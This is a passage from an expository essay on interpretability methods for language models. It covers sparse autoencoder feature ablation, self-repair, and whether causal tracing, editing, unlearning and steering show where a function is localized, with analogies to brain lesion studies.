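Otchy and colleagues call an area "instructive" for a behavior if it contributes information or computation that the rest of the system lacks, and "permissive" if the behavior merely fails when the area suddenly goes quiet. Nif is permissive for adult song. In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon 2015), Bence Ölveczky, who led the work, says that more precise instruments require more care.

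### How to remove a feature

Ablating a dictionary feature is a short calculation:

1. Run the model on a text up to the layer where the SAE was trained, and keep the activation $x$.
2. Encode $x$ to get the code $z$, then decode the code to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
3. Keep the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
4. Change one entry of the code from $z_i$ to a new value $z_i'$, most often zero.
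5. Decode the changed code and add $e$ back.
6. Let the rest of the model run on the result, and compare its output with that of the untouched run.

Because of the fifth step, everything cancels except the feature itself. If $d_i$ is the feature's direction, the edited activation is

$$x' = x - (z_i - z_i')\,d_i$$

The two-neuron example from the first section, with its features "legal text", "French" and "recipes", shows why the reconstruction error matters. Take the activation $x = (1, 1)$. The encoder gives $z = (0.25,\ 1.25,\ 0.2)$, so the text is mostly French, with traces of the other two. The reconstruction is $(0.88,\ 1.16)$, which leaves an error of $e = (0.12,\ -0.16)$. With "French" set to zero, the code decodes to $(0.13,\ 0.16)$, and adding the error gives $(0.25,\ 0)$. This is exactly $x$ minus 1.25 times the French direction. A researcher who left out the error would pass on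 $(0.13,\ 0.16)$, and so would measure the effect of dropping the error along with the effect of removing French. Some dictionaries miss a third of the variation in the activations, and with one of those, the effect of dropping the error could outweigh the effect of removing the feature.

Even in this small example, the subtraction is arithmetically exact but still changes another feature. If we feed the edited activation $(0.25,\ 0)$ back into the encoder, "recipes" also drops from 0.2 to zero. The directions overlap, so subtracting one changes how strongly the encoder responds to its neighbors.

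*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures this side effect in a toy model whose true features are known. It presents inputs that contain a single feature, ablates the matching dictionary element, and compares the drop in that feature's output with the average change in the outputs of all the other features. An element whose direction perfectly matches the true feature's can still fail this test, because the encoder may never activate it when the feature is present.

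Ablating a feature avoids most of the problems with studying stroke patients. The researcher chooses what to ablate, whereas the location of stroke damage depends on which artery is affected. The model's weights stay fixed, so nothing heals or reorganizes between the damage and the test. The control is the same model reading the same text without the ablation, so differences between individuals can't affect the comparison.

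### What to put in the feature's place

"Removing" a component means giving it another value, and the choice of value affects the result. The simplest choice is zero, but Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that neurons and larger components are seldom at zero normally, so zeroing them can do damage unrelated to their importance. Replacing the value with its average over many texts is less disruptive, but the average may still never occur in that context. Resampled ablation copies the value from a run on another text, so it is at least a value the component sometimes takes.

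Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They pair each text $x$ with a partner $x'$ that calls for the opposite answer. If a component has the value $a(x)$ on one and $a(x')$ on the other, then setting it to $v$ is a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the two values. A dose of 1 leaves the component alone, 0 removes the difference between the two texts, and −1 swaps in the partner's value.

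Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −1.5, which overshoots a complete swap. Setting it to zero on the false statement is a dose of +1.5, which strengthens the neuron's signal for "false". Averaging the effects of ablation over both kinds of statement would therefore mix two opposite interventions.

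This problem affects dictionary features less than neurons, because a feature is at zero most of the time. If a feature is at 5 on one text and 0 on the partner text, zeroing it on the first is a dose of exactly −1, which brings it to its value on the partner. The problem returns only when the feature is also weakly active on the partner, because zeroing then takes it below its value there.

Still, a value that is normal for one feature can be abnormal in combination with the values of the others. If two features are always active together in real text, deleting one produces an activation that the later layers have never received. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measured how far three common kinds of intervention, including SAEs, move activations away from natural ones. In each case the distance was larger than that between two natural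 samples, though the model's behavior sometimes stayed accurate. So when performance drops after an ablation, the feature may have supplied something the model needed, or the unfamiliar input may have disrupted the later layers, as it did HVC.

An exact ablation resembles the drug more than the permanent lesion because it is always sudden and, with frozen weights, the network has no chance to recover afterward. A researcher could train the model further after the ablation and see whether the ability returns, but it would be hard to tell recovery from relearning. Otchy and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing skills that their animals could not practice while recovering.

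### Two features that cover for each other

Exact ablation doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. Suppose features A, B and C all have strength 1 on some text. A later part of the model computes the score for the right answer as the smaller of 1 and A + B, which takes only one ordinary artificial neuron, and nothing uses C. Removing any one of the three features leaves the score at 1, so ablating them one at a time can't distinguish A and B, which are redundant, from C, which is unused.

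| Features removed | Score for the right answer |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A and C | 1 |

All three features look useless when ablated one at a time. Only removing A and B together shows that the answer depends on them. Such redundancy is plausible, since the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had two features for the "-ing" form of "grow".

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that the problem is general. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component, like B and C here, can have the same activation, the same derivative (the effect of a tiny change) and the same single-ablation effect. Any score that uses only these numbers from the intact model must then rank the two equally. Removing A first and then ablating each of them again separates them. Ablating B now causes a one-point drop, while ablating C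 still has no effect.

Zavaglia and colleagues' method for stroke patients also gives a sensible answer. It averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could be put back, and assigns half a point each to A and B and nothing to C. In a network, researchers can choose which features to ablate instead of waiting for patients with the right lesions, but the number of combinations limits what they can test. If 70 features are active at some position in a text, testing all 2,415 pairs is easy, but testing every subset is impossible because there are more than $10^{21}$.

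### Self-repair in language models

Real models behave somewhat like the toy. The best-studied case is OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which continues "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, help write that name to the output. Gong and colleagues measured how much the score for the correct name exceeds the score for the other one. This margin is 2.57 in the intact model, and ablating all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. When they ablated those eight as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

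Researchers call this self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues recount how several groups came across it by ablating one component and noting which others changed. In the most systematic study, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024) found neurons in late layers that counteract an earlier head and do so less when that head is ablated. They also attributed part of the effect to the rescaling that models apply to their activations. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

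Ahmad and colleagues think that it does have one. They gave four models of seven to nine billion parameters statements to judge as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons turned out to carry slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues then turned these core neurons' signal down in steps and watched 81 later units, all chosen because they promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. If a backup switched on only when the core failed, its contribution would stay flat for a while and then rise. What they found was close to a straight line:

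$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $E$ is how much the unit supports the correct verdict, "own" is the part of that support that does not depend on the core, and $\gamma$ is a fixed slope. The slope was negative for 52 of the 81 units, so they supported the verdict more as the core's signal weakened. It was positive for 16, and 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at doses in between. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

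On this account, some units counteract the core all the time and stop when it is removed, so nothing gets repaired. "Backup head" would then be a misleading name, because it describes what a head does in a damaged model. The evidence for the straight line covers only doses between −1 and 1, and in the true-or-false task it concerns units picked for their vocabulary, so other kinds of compensation may exist. Gong and colleagues' results are compatible with this account. Single ablation in the intact model identified the eight compensating heads slightly better than chance (0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so those heads are probably not completely dormant. Comparing each head's effect before and after the removal of the first three raised this score to 0.94.

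These experiments concern heads and neurons, but there is little reason to expect features to behave differently. Ablating a feature subtracts a vector from the activation, as ablating a head does, and in both cases the later layers compute their outputs from the changed activation.

### Brain methods applied to language models

Some researchers have applied methods from brain science to neural networks almost unchanged. One is the *contrast localizer*, a standard procedure in brain imaging. People do two tasks that ideally differ in only one mental function, and researchers attribute that function to the regions that are more active during the first task.

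Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tried this on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. For theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief to ten about an outdated photograph. For mathematics, they compared sums of numbers from 100 to 200 to sums of numbers from 1 to 20. They scored every unit by how much more active it was in the first condition, set the top 1 percent to zero, and gave the model multiple-choice tests. For comparison, they also zeroed the bottom 1 percent and, separately, 15 random sets of units.

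Removing the top units did not hurt performance significantly more than removing the others. On a math test, removing the bottom units hurt performance most. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the units found with arithmetic did more damage than removing those found with the false-belief stories.

This result counts against the localizer, though perhaps less than it seems to. Scores could be negative, so the lowest-scoring units were those that responded more strongly to the control condition, and for mathematics the control condition was also arithmetic. There is no reason to expect such units to be idle. Jamaa and colleagues attribute the result to the narrow sets of stories and sums. Zeroing the units may also have contributed. Hanna and colleagues raise this concern about an earlier study, in which zeroing the units found by a language localizer did impair language. A few neurons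 in these models have values up to 20 times larger than their neighbors', so a comparison of activations is likely to select them, and disturbing them severely damages the model's performance whatever their role.

Hanna and colleagues used a stricter method to look for something like a double dissociation. Some neuroscientists hold that the brain handles the form of language (grammar, word endings) separately from its use for reasoning and knowledge. The researchers chose five formal tasks, such as continuing "the keys on the cabinet" with "are", and five functional tasks, such as naming a country's capital. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they searched for each task's circuit, the smallest set of connections that keeps at least 85 percent of the performance when all other connections get their values from a contrasting prompt. Unlike ordinary lesions, this method tests whether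 a part is *sufficient* for a task.

Two comparisons of the circuits gave different results. The first measured overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. Median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. This difference is small, so the formal tasks had no common "language area". The second comparison ran one task's circuit on another task and measured the share of performance that survived. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, while the medians between the two types were 0.01 and 0.05. This is a dissociation of a kind, and it was clearer when the analysis was repeated with neurons. But recovering a ninth of another task's performance is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

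Other teams have tried to give language models aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that targeted lesions can isolate circuits for distinct language functions, but that the resulting symptom profiles are highly entangled. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) finds that the effects of some lesions broadly resemble some human diagnoses, but the rate and mixture of symptoms differ greatly. It takes this as a sign that human aphasias reflect accidents of how the human brain is organized.

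All of this work ablates units, circuits or parameters. The central failure in Jamaa's experiment was that the units most active during a task were not the ones the task most depended on. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) finds the same mismatch with SAE features. Researchers usually look for the features behind a behavior by ranking them on how closely their activity tracks it. In one example, where the answer is "Turkish", ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the answer's probability, even though it changed the activation far more than ablating the 23rd-ranked feature did. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, so its rank gave no indication that it had been suppressing the answer.

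### From relevance to role

Hu and colleagues distinguish between a component's causal *relevance* and its causal *role*. A component is relevant to a behavior if changing it changes the behavior, and its role is the operation it performs. The silencing experiment shows that Nif is relevant to song, but Nif's role is not to produce the song. They recommend that researchers state the operation they have in mind and work out what an intervention should change, where and when, and what should stay the same.

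They also consider how the parts depend on one another, using an experiment on mice as an example. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in a motor planning area on both sides of its brain predicts which movement is coming. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed and then quickly returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the end of the wait. Both experiments were needed to show that each side can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

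Exact intervention is most valuable for testing combinations that take years to arrange in animals but minutes in a network. Gong and colleagues did the counterpart of silencing both sides. They removed the three name-writing heads and froze the compensating heads at their values in the intact model. The margin fell sharply, which shows that the change in the compensating heads was sustaining the behavior. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did about as much damage. The compensating heads did not stand out in those cases, so they respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

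A network also allows cuts that surgeons cannot make in a brain. A researcher can delete a component's contribution to the input of one later component and leave all its other effects in place. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) did this with heads that retrieve information from earlier in a text. After full ablation of these heads, their backup heads contributed more. When only the direct paths to selected later heads were cut, the backups hardly responded or contributed slightly less, while heads that normally suppress copying contributed more. The backups' response therefore depends on more than the loss of that direct input, which full ablation alone could not have shown.

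Comparing the effects of setting a feature to zero and to its average can also be informative. Suppose that zeroing a feature ruins the model's French, but holding it at its average strength over texts in many languages does no harm. Then the model's French depends on the feature being present but not on changes in its strength, which is what Otchy and colleagues mean by permissive. The average must not come from French texts alone, because that value would itself signal French and the test would show nothing. If both ablations do the same damage, the feature probably carries information that the model uses. Cutting individual paths can then help show how the model uses it. A feature that raises the scores of French words directly should have its effect through its path to the output, while one that sets up the grammar should have its effect through the later layers.

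A bare label such as "French" yields none of these predictions. An ablation can prove the label wrong only after someone adds a claim about what the later layers do with the feature.

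## Whether changing behavior at a location shows that a function is there

In ablation, researchers remove part of a network and look for a loss of ability. They can also change a part to produce a specific new behavior. If that behavior appears, they conclude that what they changed is represented in that part. This inference seems safer than one from a lesion, because almost any damage can make a model worse at geography, but few changes will make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome without changing its other answers about Europe.

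From the 1930s, Wilder Penfield in Montreal stimulated the exposed cortex of awake epilepsy patients with an electrode. At some points a hand moved, and at points on the temporal lobe a few patients heard music. This doesn't show that the tune was stored under the electrode, because electric current also excites nerve fibers, which carry the activity to connected regions. The music may have depended on one of those regions instead. Activity spreads in neural networks too, because whatever a researcher adds at one layer passes through all the later ones.

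### Facts that can be edited almost anywhere

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave the first strong counterexample to the inference. They compared two methods that researchers had used together, one for finding where a model stores a fact and one for changing that fact.

The first method is causal tracing, which works like this:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In their example, "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
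2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that stand for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one word and a few neighboring layers, paste in the saved activations from the first run.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability comes back:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

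If pasting raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5. A large effect means the pasted activations carry much of what the model needs to answer "Seattle".

The second method, ROME, changes weights. It works on an MLP, the block of ordinary neurons in a layer, and alters the table of weights $W$ through which the block writes its output:

$$W' = W + u\,v^{\top}$$

Roughly, $v$ responds to the subject of the fact, and $u$ is what the block now adds whenever that subject appears. In one example, the edit makes the model continue "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden". ROME edits a layer chosen from the average results of causal tracing.

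Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing finds the place to edit, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. Edits at layer 6, ROME's usual layer, worked very slightly worse on the facts that tracing located around that layer (the correlation was −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent.

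These figures need careful interpretation because the edits hardly ever failed. On average, ROME achieved 99 percent of the possible improvement at layer 6 and more than 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last. That leaves very little variation for tracing to predict, and the 94.7 percent probably reflects mostly that the last layer is a bad place to edit. But the lack of failures also weakens the inference from a successful edit to a fact's location, because researchers could overwrite many facts in layers 4 to 9 even though tracing had placed them in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship when they scored the edits on paraphrased prompts or on similar subjects that should have stayed the same.

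The researchers also tested whether a fact's location matters more for erasing or strengthening the fact than for inserting a falsehood. Across these tasks and several editing methods, tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation in editing success. The relationship was clearest in a task with little practical use, where they trained the model to give the right answer while noise obscured the subject, as it does in tracing, but even there tracing added only about 3 points.

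Their explanation is that each layer adds to a running total, so one strong edit can override what five or ten other layers contribute. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They do not conclude that causal tracing is worthless. Researchers trace a fact to find where the information travels in the unedited model, and they edit it to find where a change would be effective. If these are separate questions, a successful edit can't confirm a tracing result, though many papers had used edits that way.

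### Truthfulness in random attention heads

A defender of editing could object that Hase and colleagues tested a poor localization method. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, therefore built a case where the evidence from editing looks about as strong as it could be.

They started from an earlier study of truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. The study used 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, each with some true and some false answers. For each head, the method trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether the answer the model was just given is true or false. It keeps the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these, it subtracts the head's average output on false answers from its average output on true ones. Adding a multiple of this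 difference to the head's output while the model generates text makes the model's answers more truthful.

As a first control, Wang and Veitch drew 16 heads at random, computed the same kind of difference for each, and added it. They repeated this 16 times. The random heads did much worse ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$) and often had no visible effect on truthfulness. Most people would have concluded from this control alone that truthfulness was localized.

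But the edit and the choice of heads both came from the same activations. At a head where the probe does badly, the difference between the averages may be mostly noise, so the random heads had received a worse edit. A fair comparison needs the *best* edit at each site. To find it, they used a light form of fine-tuning that rewards true answers over false ones. Normally the heads of a layer add $\sum_h W_h o_h$ to the running total, where $o_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $W_h$ is a table of weights. The edited layer also adds

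$$\langle a, o\rangle \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen heads, $b_h$ is a learned vector for each of them, and $\langle a, o\rangle$ is a learned strength that depends on the current input.

With this edit, the 16 probed heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, and the 16 random heads often did too. The score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, so a model could not score well by declining to answer.

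An edit may succeed too easily when it can change sixteen heads, so the researchers also edited heads one at a time. Of 24 heads chosen at random, 5 were each as effective on their own as the full fine-tuning, and none of the 5 had high probe accuracy. If someone had published a result for just one of these heads, it would have been hard not to conclude that truthfulness is localized there.

The single-head edit is less local than it sounds. Only the $b$ vectors are confined to the chosen head, while the strength $\langle a, o\rangle$ can draw on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Edits to the probed heads could draw on all 32 too, so the result still means that the heads where researchers could best read truthfulness were not the special ones for producing it. It does not mean that any head would work, since 19 of the 24 fell short.

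Editing the probed heads was still slightly better at raising the probability of true answers from a fixed list, but not at changing what the model wrote. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes, but they don't regard this as rigorous evidence either.

### Removing facts from a known place

In both studies, nobody knew where the model stored the fact or the truthfulness. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing the location themselves. Unlearning means making a trained model forget something, such as private data, without retraining it from scratch. Localized unlearning changes only the weights that supposedly hold the knowledge, in the hope of leaving everything else intact.

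They first tested three existing localization methods on facts about fictitious authors. Each method picked a tenth of the model's "value vectors", the vectors that individual MLP neurons write when active. In both models tested, a random tenth balanced forgetting and retention better than the tenth picked by any of the three methods.

That could just mean the methods pick the wrong locations. To test this, the researchers trained each model on the facts it should keep, then taught it the remaining facts while allowing only a random tenth of the value vectors to change, so they knew where the new knowledge was. They then made the model unlearn those remaining facts by changing either the same tenth or a different random tenth. Across two models, four unlearning methods and two measures, changing the true location had no significant advantage (the smallest p-value was 0.31). Five random seeds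 per comparison are too few to detect a small benefit, but a large one should have appeared.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, give a reason not to dismiss location entirely. They planted personal details of invented people in known weights, using a separate random 5 percent of the eligible weights for each of six groups of people. They then tested whether unlearning methods changed the weights that held the details. Their score is the chance that a random weight from the set holding the details shows more sign of unlearning than a random weight from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller of their two models, the best existing method suppressed the addresses well but scored 0.515. A simple method that used the known locations scored 0.915.

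The difference appeared when they trained the models a little further on other people's details and asked for the deleted addresses again. The models produced more of those addresses when the existing methods had been used to delete them than when the informed method had. So a model may stop producing an address because of changes in many places, even though someone could still recover it.

The evidence for this is weaker than the headline result suggests. The informed method differs from its rivals in both its training objective and where it edits, and the best existing method resisted recovery equally well for phone and license numbers. Lee and colleagues made a cleaner comparison because they kept the objective fixed and changed only the edit location, but they measured forgetting and retention and did not try to recover the facts. The two results are compatible if location matters little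 for suppressing a fact but more for erasing it.

### Three meanings of "localized"

By now "localized" has stood for at least three claims about a site, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| X is readable here | Predict X from the activations at the site, on new texts | The same kind of predictor at random sites of the same size |
| X is causally needed here | Ablate the site and measure the loss | Ablate random sites that are equally active, alone and in combination |
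| X is editable here | Change the site and measure the new behavior | The same edit, with as much tuning, at matched random sites |

Combinations of ablations matter for the second claim because self-repair can hide the effect of a single one. For the third, the control has to match the original edit in the kind and size of component and in the effort spent. Wang and Veitch's first control used the same recipe at random heads and was misleading, because the recipe worked well only where the probe was. Matching the depth in the network also helps, since one layer can be a better place to edit than another regardless of which fact is edited.

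Without the control in the last row, we can still conclude that editing this location changes the model's behavior, but not that the location is special. That may be enough for someone who only wants more truthful answers, but not for someone who wants to monitor 16 heads for signs of lying, because the model could change its answers through other heads.

In practice, too, one of these three claims can hold without another, so a researcher has to show each one separately. In Alpaca, for example, probes could read truthfulness from certain heads, but editing elsewhere in the model changed it just as effectively.

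### From heads to dictionary features

Steering a dictionary feature is the same calculation as ablating it, except that the new value is high instead of zero. Wang and Veitch's edit to a single head has more than 4,000 learned numbers, all fitted to the behavior they wanted, so the edit itself could supply the truthfulness. It is less clear whether the same objection applies to steering, because a feature's direction comes from SAE training, which uses no examples of the wanted behavior, and the researcher chooses only the feature and the strength.

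That should make steering better evidence, if features do steer toward their labels. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Christopher Potts helped to build, tests this on a large scale. It uses feature labels from Gemma Scope, 500 for each of four layers across two models, and tests whether steering can get the model to include the labeled concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The total is the harmonic mean of these scores, so a low score on any of them lowers it sharply. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2, and one that keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question gets 0.

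Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive with either, and they also did worse than a direction that takes a few lines of code to compute: the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

Prompting's better result is weak evidence about where a concept is represented, since models are known to follow instructions. The simple difference is stronger evidence against the feature as the concept's location. It is another direction at the same layer, much as a random head is another head, and it produced the concept better than the feature labeled with that concept.

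Some of the problem was with the labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the machine-written labels with tags that people had put on their Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They matched a tag to a feature when the feature was often active on posts with the tag and seldom on others, and they tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. With these changes, SAEs came close to AxBench's fine-tuning baseline, though not to prompting. The full procedure also drops features that fail a quick test of their effect on the output, so it partly selects for features that steer well. But they report that features chosen by activity alone were also "surprisingly causal of their identified labels".

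That quick test comes from *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), which gives each feature two scores. Both use the words that the feature's direction would promote if applied directly to the output. The input score is high if the feature is active on those words, and the output score is high if steering the feature makes the model write them. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores steered poorly even when they looked relevant to the concept. Dictionary features can therefore also be readable without being useful for editing behavior, which matters because researchers usually label features by the inputs that activate them.

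### One feature, many effects

A feature can also have a real effect that differs from one text to the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to measure this. They ablate the same feature in up to 64 contexts and record each time how the scores of all possible next words change. Each list of changes is a vector. They scale it to length one, call it $v_i$, and average the agreement over all pairs:

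$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

$C$ is 1 if the feature always pushes the output in the same direction, and −1 if there are two contexts and the feature has exactly opposite effects in them. When $C$ is low, further tests look for other patterns, such as effects that fall into a few groups or lie in a low-dimensional space.

They tried this on three kinds of SAE for a small Gemma model. A standard procedure had selected features as carriers of the country a city belongs to, and 10,632 of these were active in enough contexts to analyze. Only 25 had a single consistent direction of effect. Between 14 and 36 percent, depending on the SAE, showed a looser low-dimensional pattern, and most of the rest were diffuse or fitted no category.

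Features for operations such as copying were even less consistent, because a feature that helps to copy a word from earlier in the text should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another. In one task, the researchers gave the model invented rules, for example that a list containing "produce" and "smell" calls for the answer "find". When they ablated nine features that were active throughout this task, accuracy fell from 100 to 18.4 percent. Ablating nine other features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, left accuracy at 93.6 percent on average. This comparison is strong evidence that the model needs the original nine features, but changing them still doesn't push the output in a fixed direction.

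This is evidence against treating a failure to steer as proof that a label is wrong. The label "copying" might be accurate for a feature that is useless for steering. The study is limited to one layer of one model, and it measures only how removing features, rather than amplifying them, affects the next word.

### The best case for steering

An experiment is often convincing because someone predicted its result. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from the SAE's weights alone how hard a feature would be to steer. For features related to refusing harmful requests, they found the smallest steering strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with many close neighbors in the dictionary tended to need less strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength reached −0.546 in one layer of the larger Gemma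 model, but it was weaker in most other cases and vanished in the deepest layer tested in the smaller model. Crowding helped to rank features by required strength but hardly helped to predict the strength itself.

Their explanation counts against localization, though. Feature directions overlap, so moving the activation by 5 along one feature also moves it by 3 along a neighbor whose cosine with that feature is 0.6. If the neighbors also promote refusal, they add to the effect. A feature may therefore be easy to steer because of its neighbors, in which case the whole group causes the refusals.

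A better prediction would specify the effect. Suppose a feature is active on texts about the Golden Gate Bridge, and someone predicts in writing, before any steering, that amplifying it will make the model bring up that bridge rather than bridges in general or San Francisco. If this happens, coincidence is a poor explanation, because nobody fitted the direction to the outcome and a random direction would hardly ever make the model bring up one particular bridge. Jørgensen and Hansen add that labels based on texts can be an accident of the collection the texts came from, and that steering does not share this weakness.

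Choosing the feature after seeing the results would undermine the argument. A dictionary can have a million entries, and a researcher who steers with hundreds of them and reports only the best has much of the freedom that Wang and Veitch had in fitting their edit. In a fairer test, the researcher would pick 100 labeled features at random, fix the rule for setting the strength in advance, steer with each feature, and ask judges to match the resulting texts to the labels. Judges who guessed would get about one match right. Each feature would serve as a control for the other 99, which adapts the test at matched random sites to a dictionary.

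Success would show that the later layers use the direction as information about the bridge, which an edit fitted to the behavior cannot show. Testing whether the model relies on the feature when it writes about the bridge unprompted requires ablating the feature at the strengths it has in ordinary text.

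## Features as products of a training objective rather than anatomy

A dictionary feature exists only relative to the loss, settings and texts used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whereas an anatomist can point to a region of the brain before anyone has said what it does. Broca and Pierre Marie, for example, disagreed about what Tan's brain showed, but they were arguing about the same damaged tissue.

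Defenders of dictionaries argue that SAE training avoids the localizers' error because it doesn't start from a list of faculties the way Gall did. They say that SAEs find features by function, and that a direction running through every neuron in a layer can hardly be assigned to the wrong spot. Critics answer that a brain region can still be studied after neuroscientists drop its label. If a feature's label fails, they argue, the label may be wrong or the dictionary may have divided up the activations badly, and there is no independent border to check the feature against.

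Defenders of the analogy use "function" loosely. An SAE's loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction of activations, regardless of how the model uses them. The SAE therefore learns sparse descriptions that may not match how the model divides up its computation, and in at least one common situation they predictably don't.

### The arithmetic of absorption

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" as orthogonal unit vectors $a$ and $b$. Since "short" starts with S, $b$ never occurs without $a$. If we ignore everything else, the activation is $a$ on "sun" and $a + b$ on "short".

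Most people would want a dictionary with the two features $a$ and $b$. But a dictionary with $a$ and the mixed direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ is cheaper:

| Word | Activation | Code with $a$ and $b$ | Penalty | Code with $a$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | $a$ | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| "short" | $a+b$ | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer the first. An ordinary encoder can also produce the code with the lower penalty. If its two rows are $a - b$ and $\sqrt{2}\,b$, the feature activations are 1 and 0 on "sun", and 0 and 1.41 on "short". The first feature still has exactly the direction $a$, and anyone who looked at the words that activate it would label it "starts with S", even though it is inactive on "short".

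Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and proved that the loss keeps falling as absorption increases. They let the mixed direction grow longer than one, which lowers the penalty on "short" from 2 to 1. If the length is fixed at one, the penalty is 1.62 when half of $a$ is absorbed and 1.41 when all of it is, so absorption still lowers the penalty, but by less.

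They also trained SAEs on artificial data with four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one direction, present in 5 percent of inputs, occurred only with another, present in 25 percent, the SAE learned the pattern in the table. By the arithmetic above, this lowers the average penalty for the two directions only from 0.30 to 0.27, but nothing in the loss offsets this reduction. A weaker form of the pattern appeared even when the hierarchy wasn't strict. When the rarer direction appeared alone 5 percent of the time, the feature for the common one stayed active in the shared cases, but at about two thirds of its normal strength.

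### Absorption in real models

To measure absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues used spelling, because the right answer is known for every word. For each letter, they trained a probe on the model's activations and looked for the SAE feature that best matched it. In one Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 features, feature 6510 looks like a good "starts with S" feature. But it is inactive on "short", although the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Instead, feature 1085 is active, as it is on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

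Feature 1085 is only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe's "S" direction as feature 6510, but it is about five times as strong on the word "short", so it supplies a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other feature did. Once the probe's direction was removed from feature 1085, ablating the rest had no significant effect. So the model was getting the S from a feature that would naturally be labeled "short".

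"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Its count is probably too low because it leaves out words on which the first-letter feature is weakly active and words where several features share the absorbed direction.

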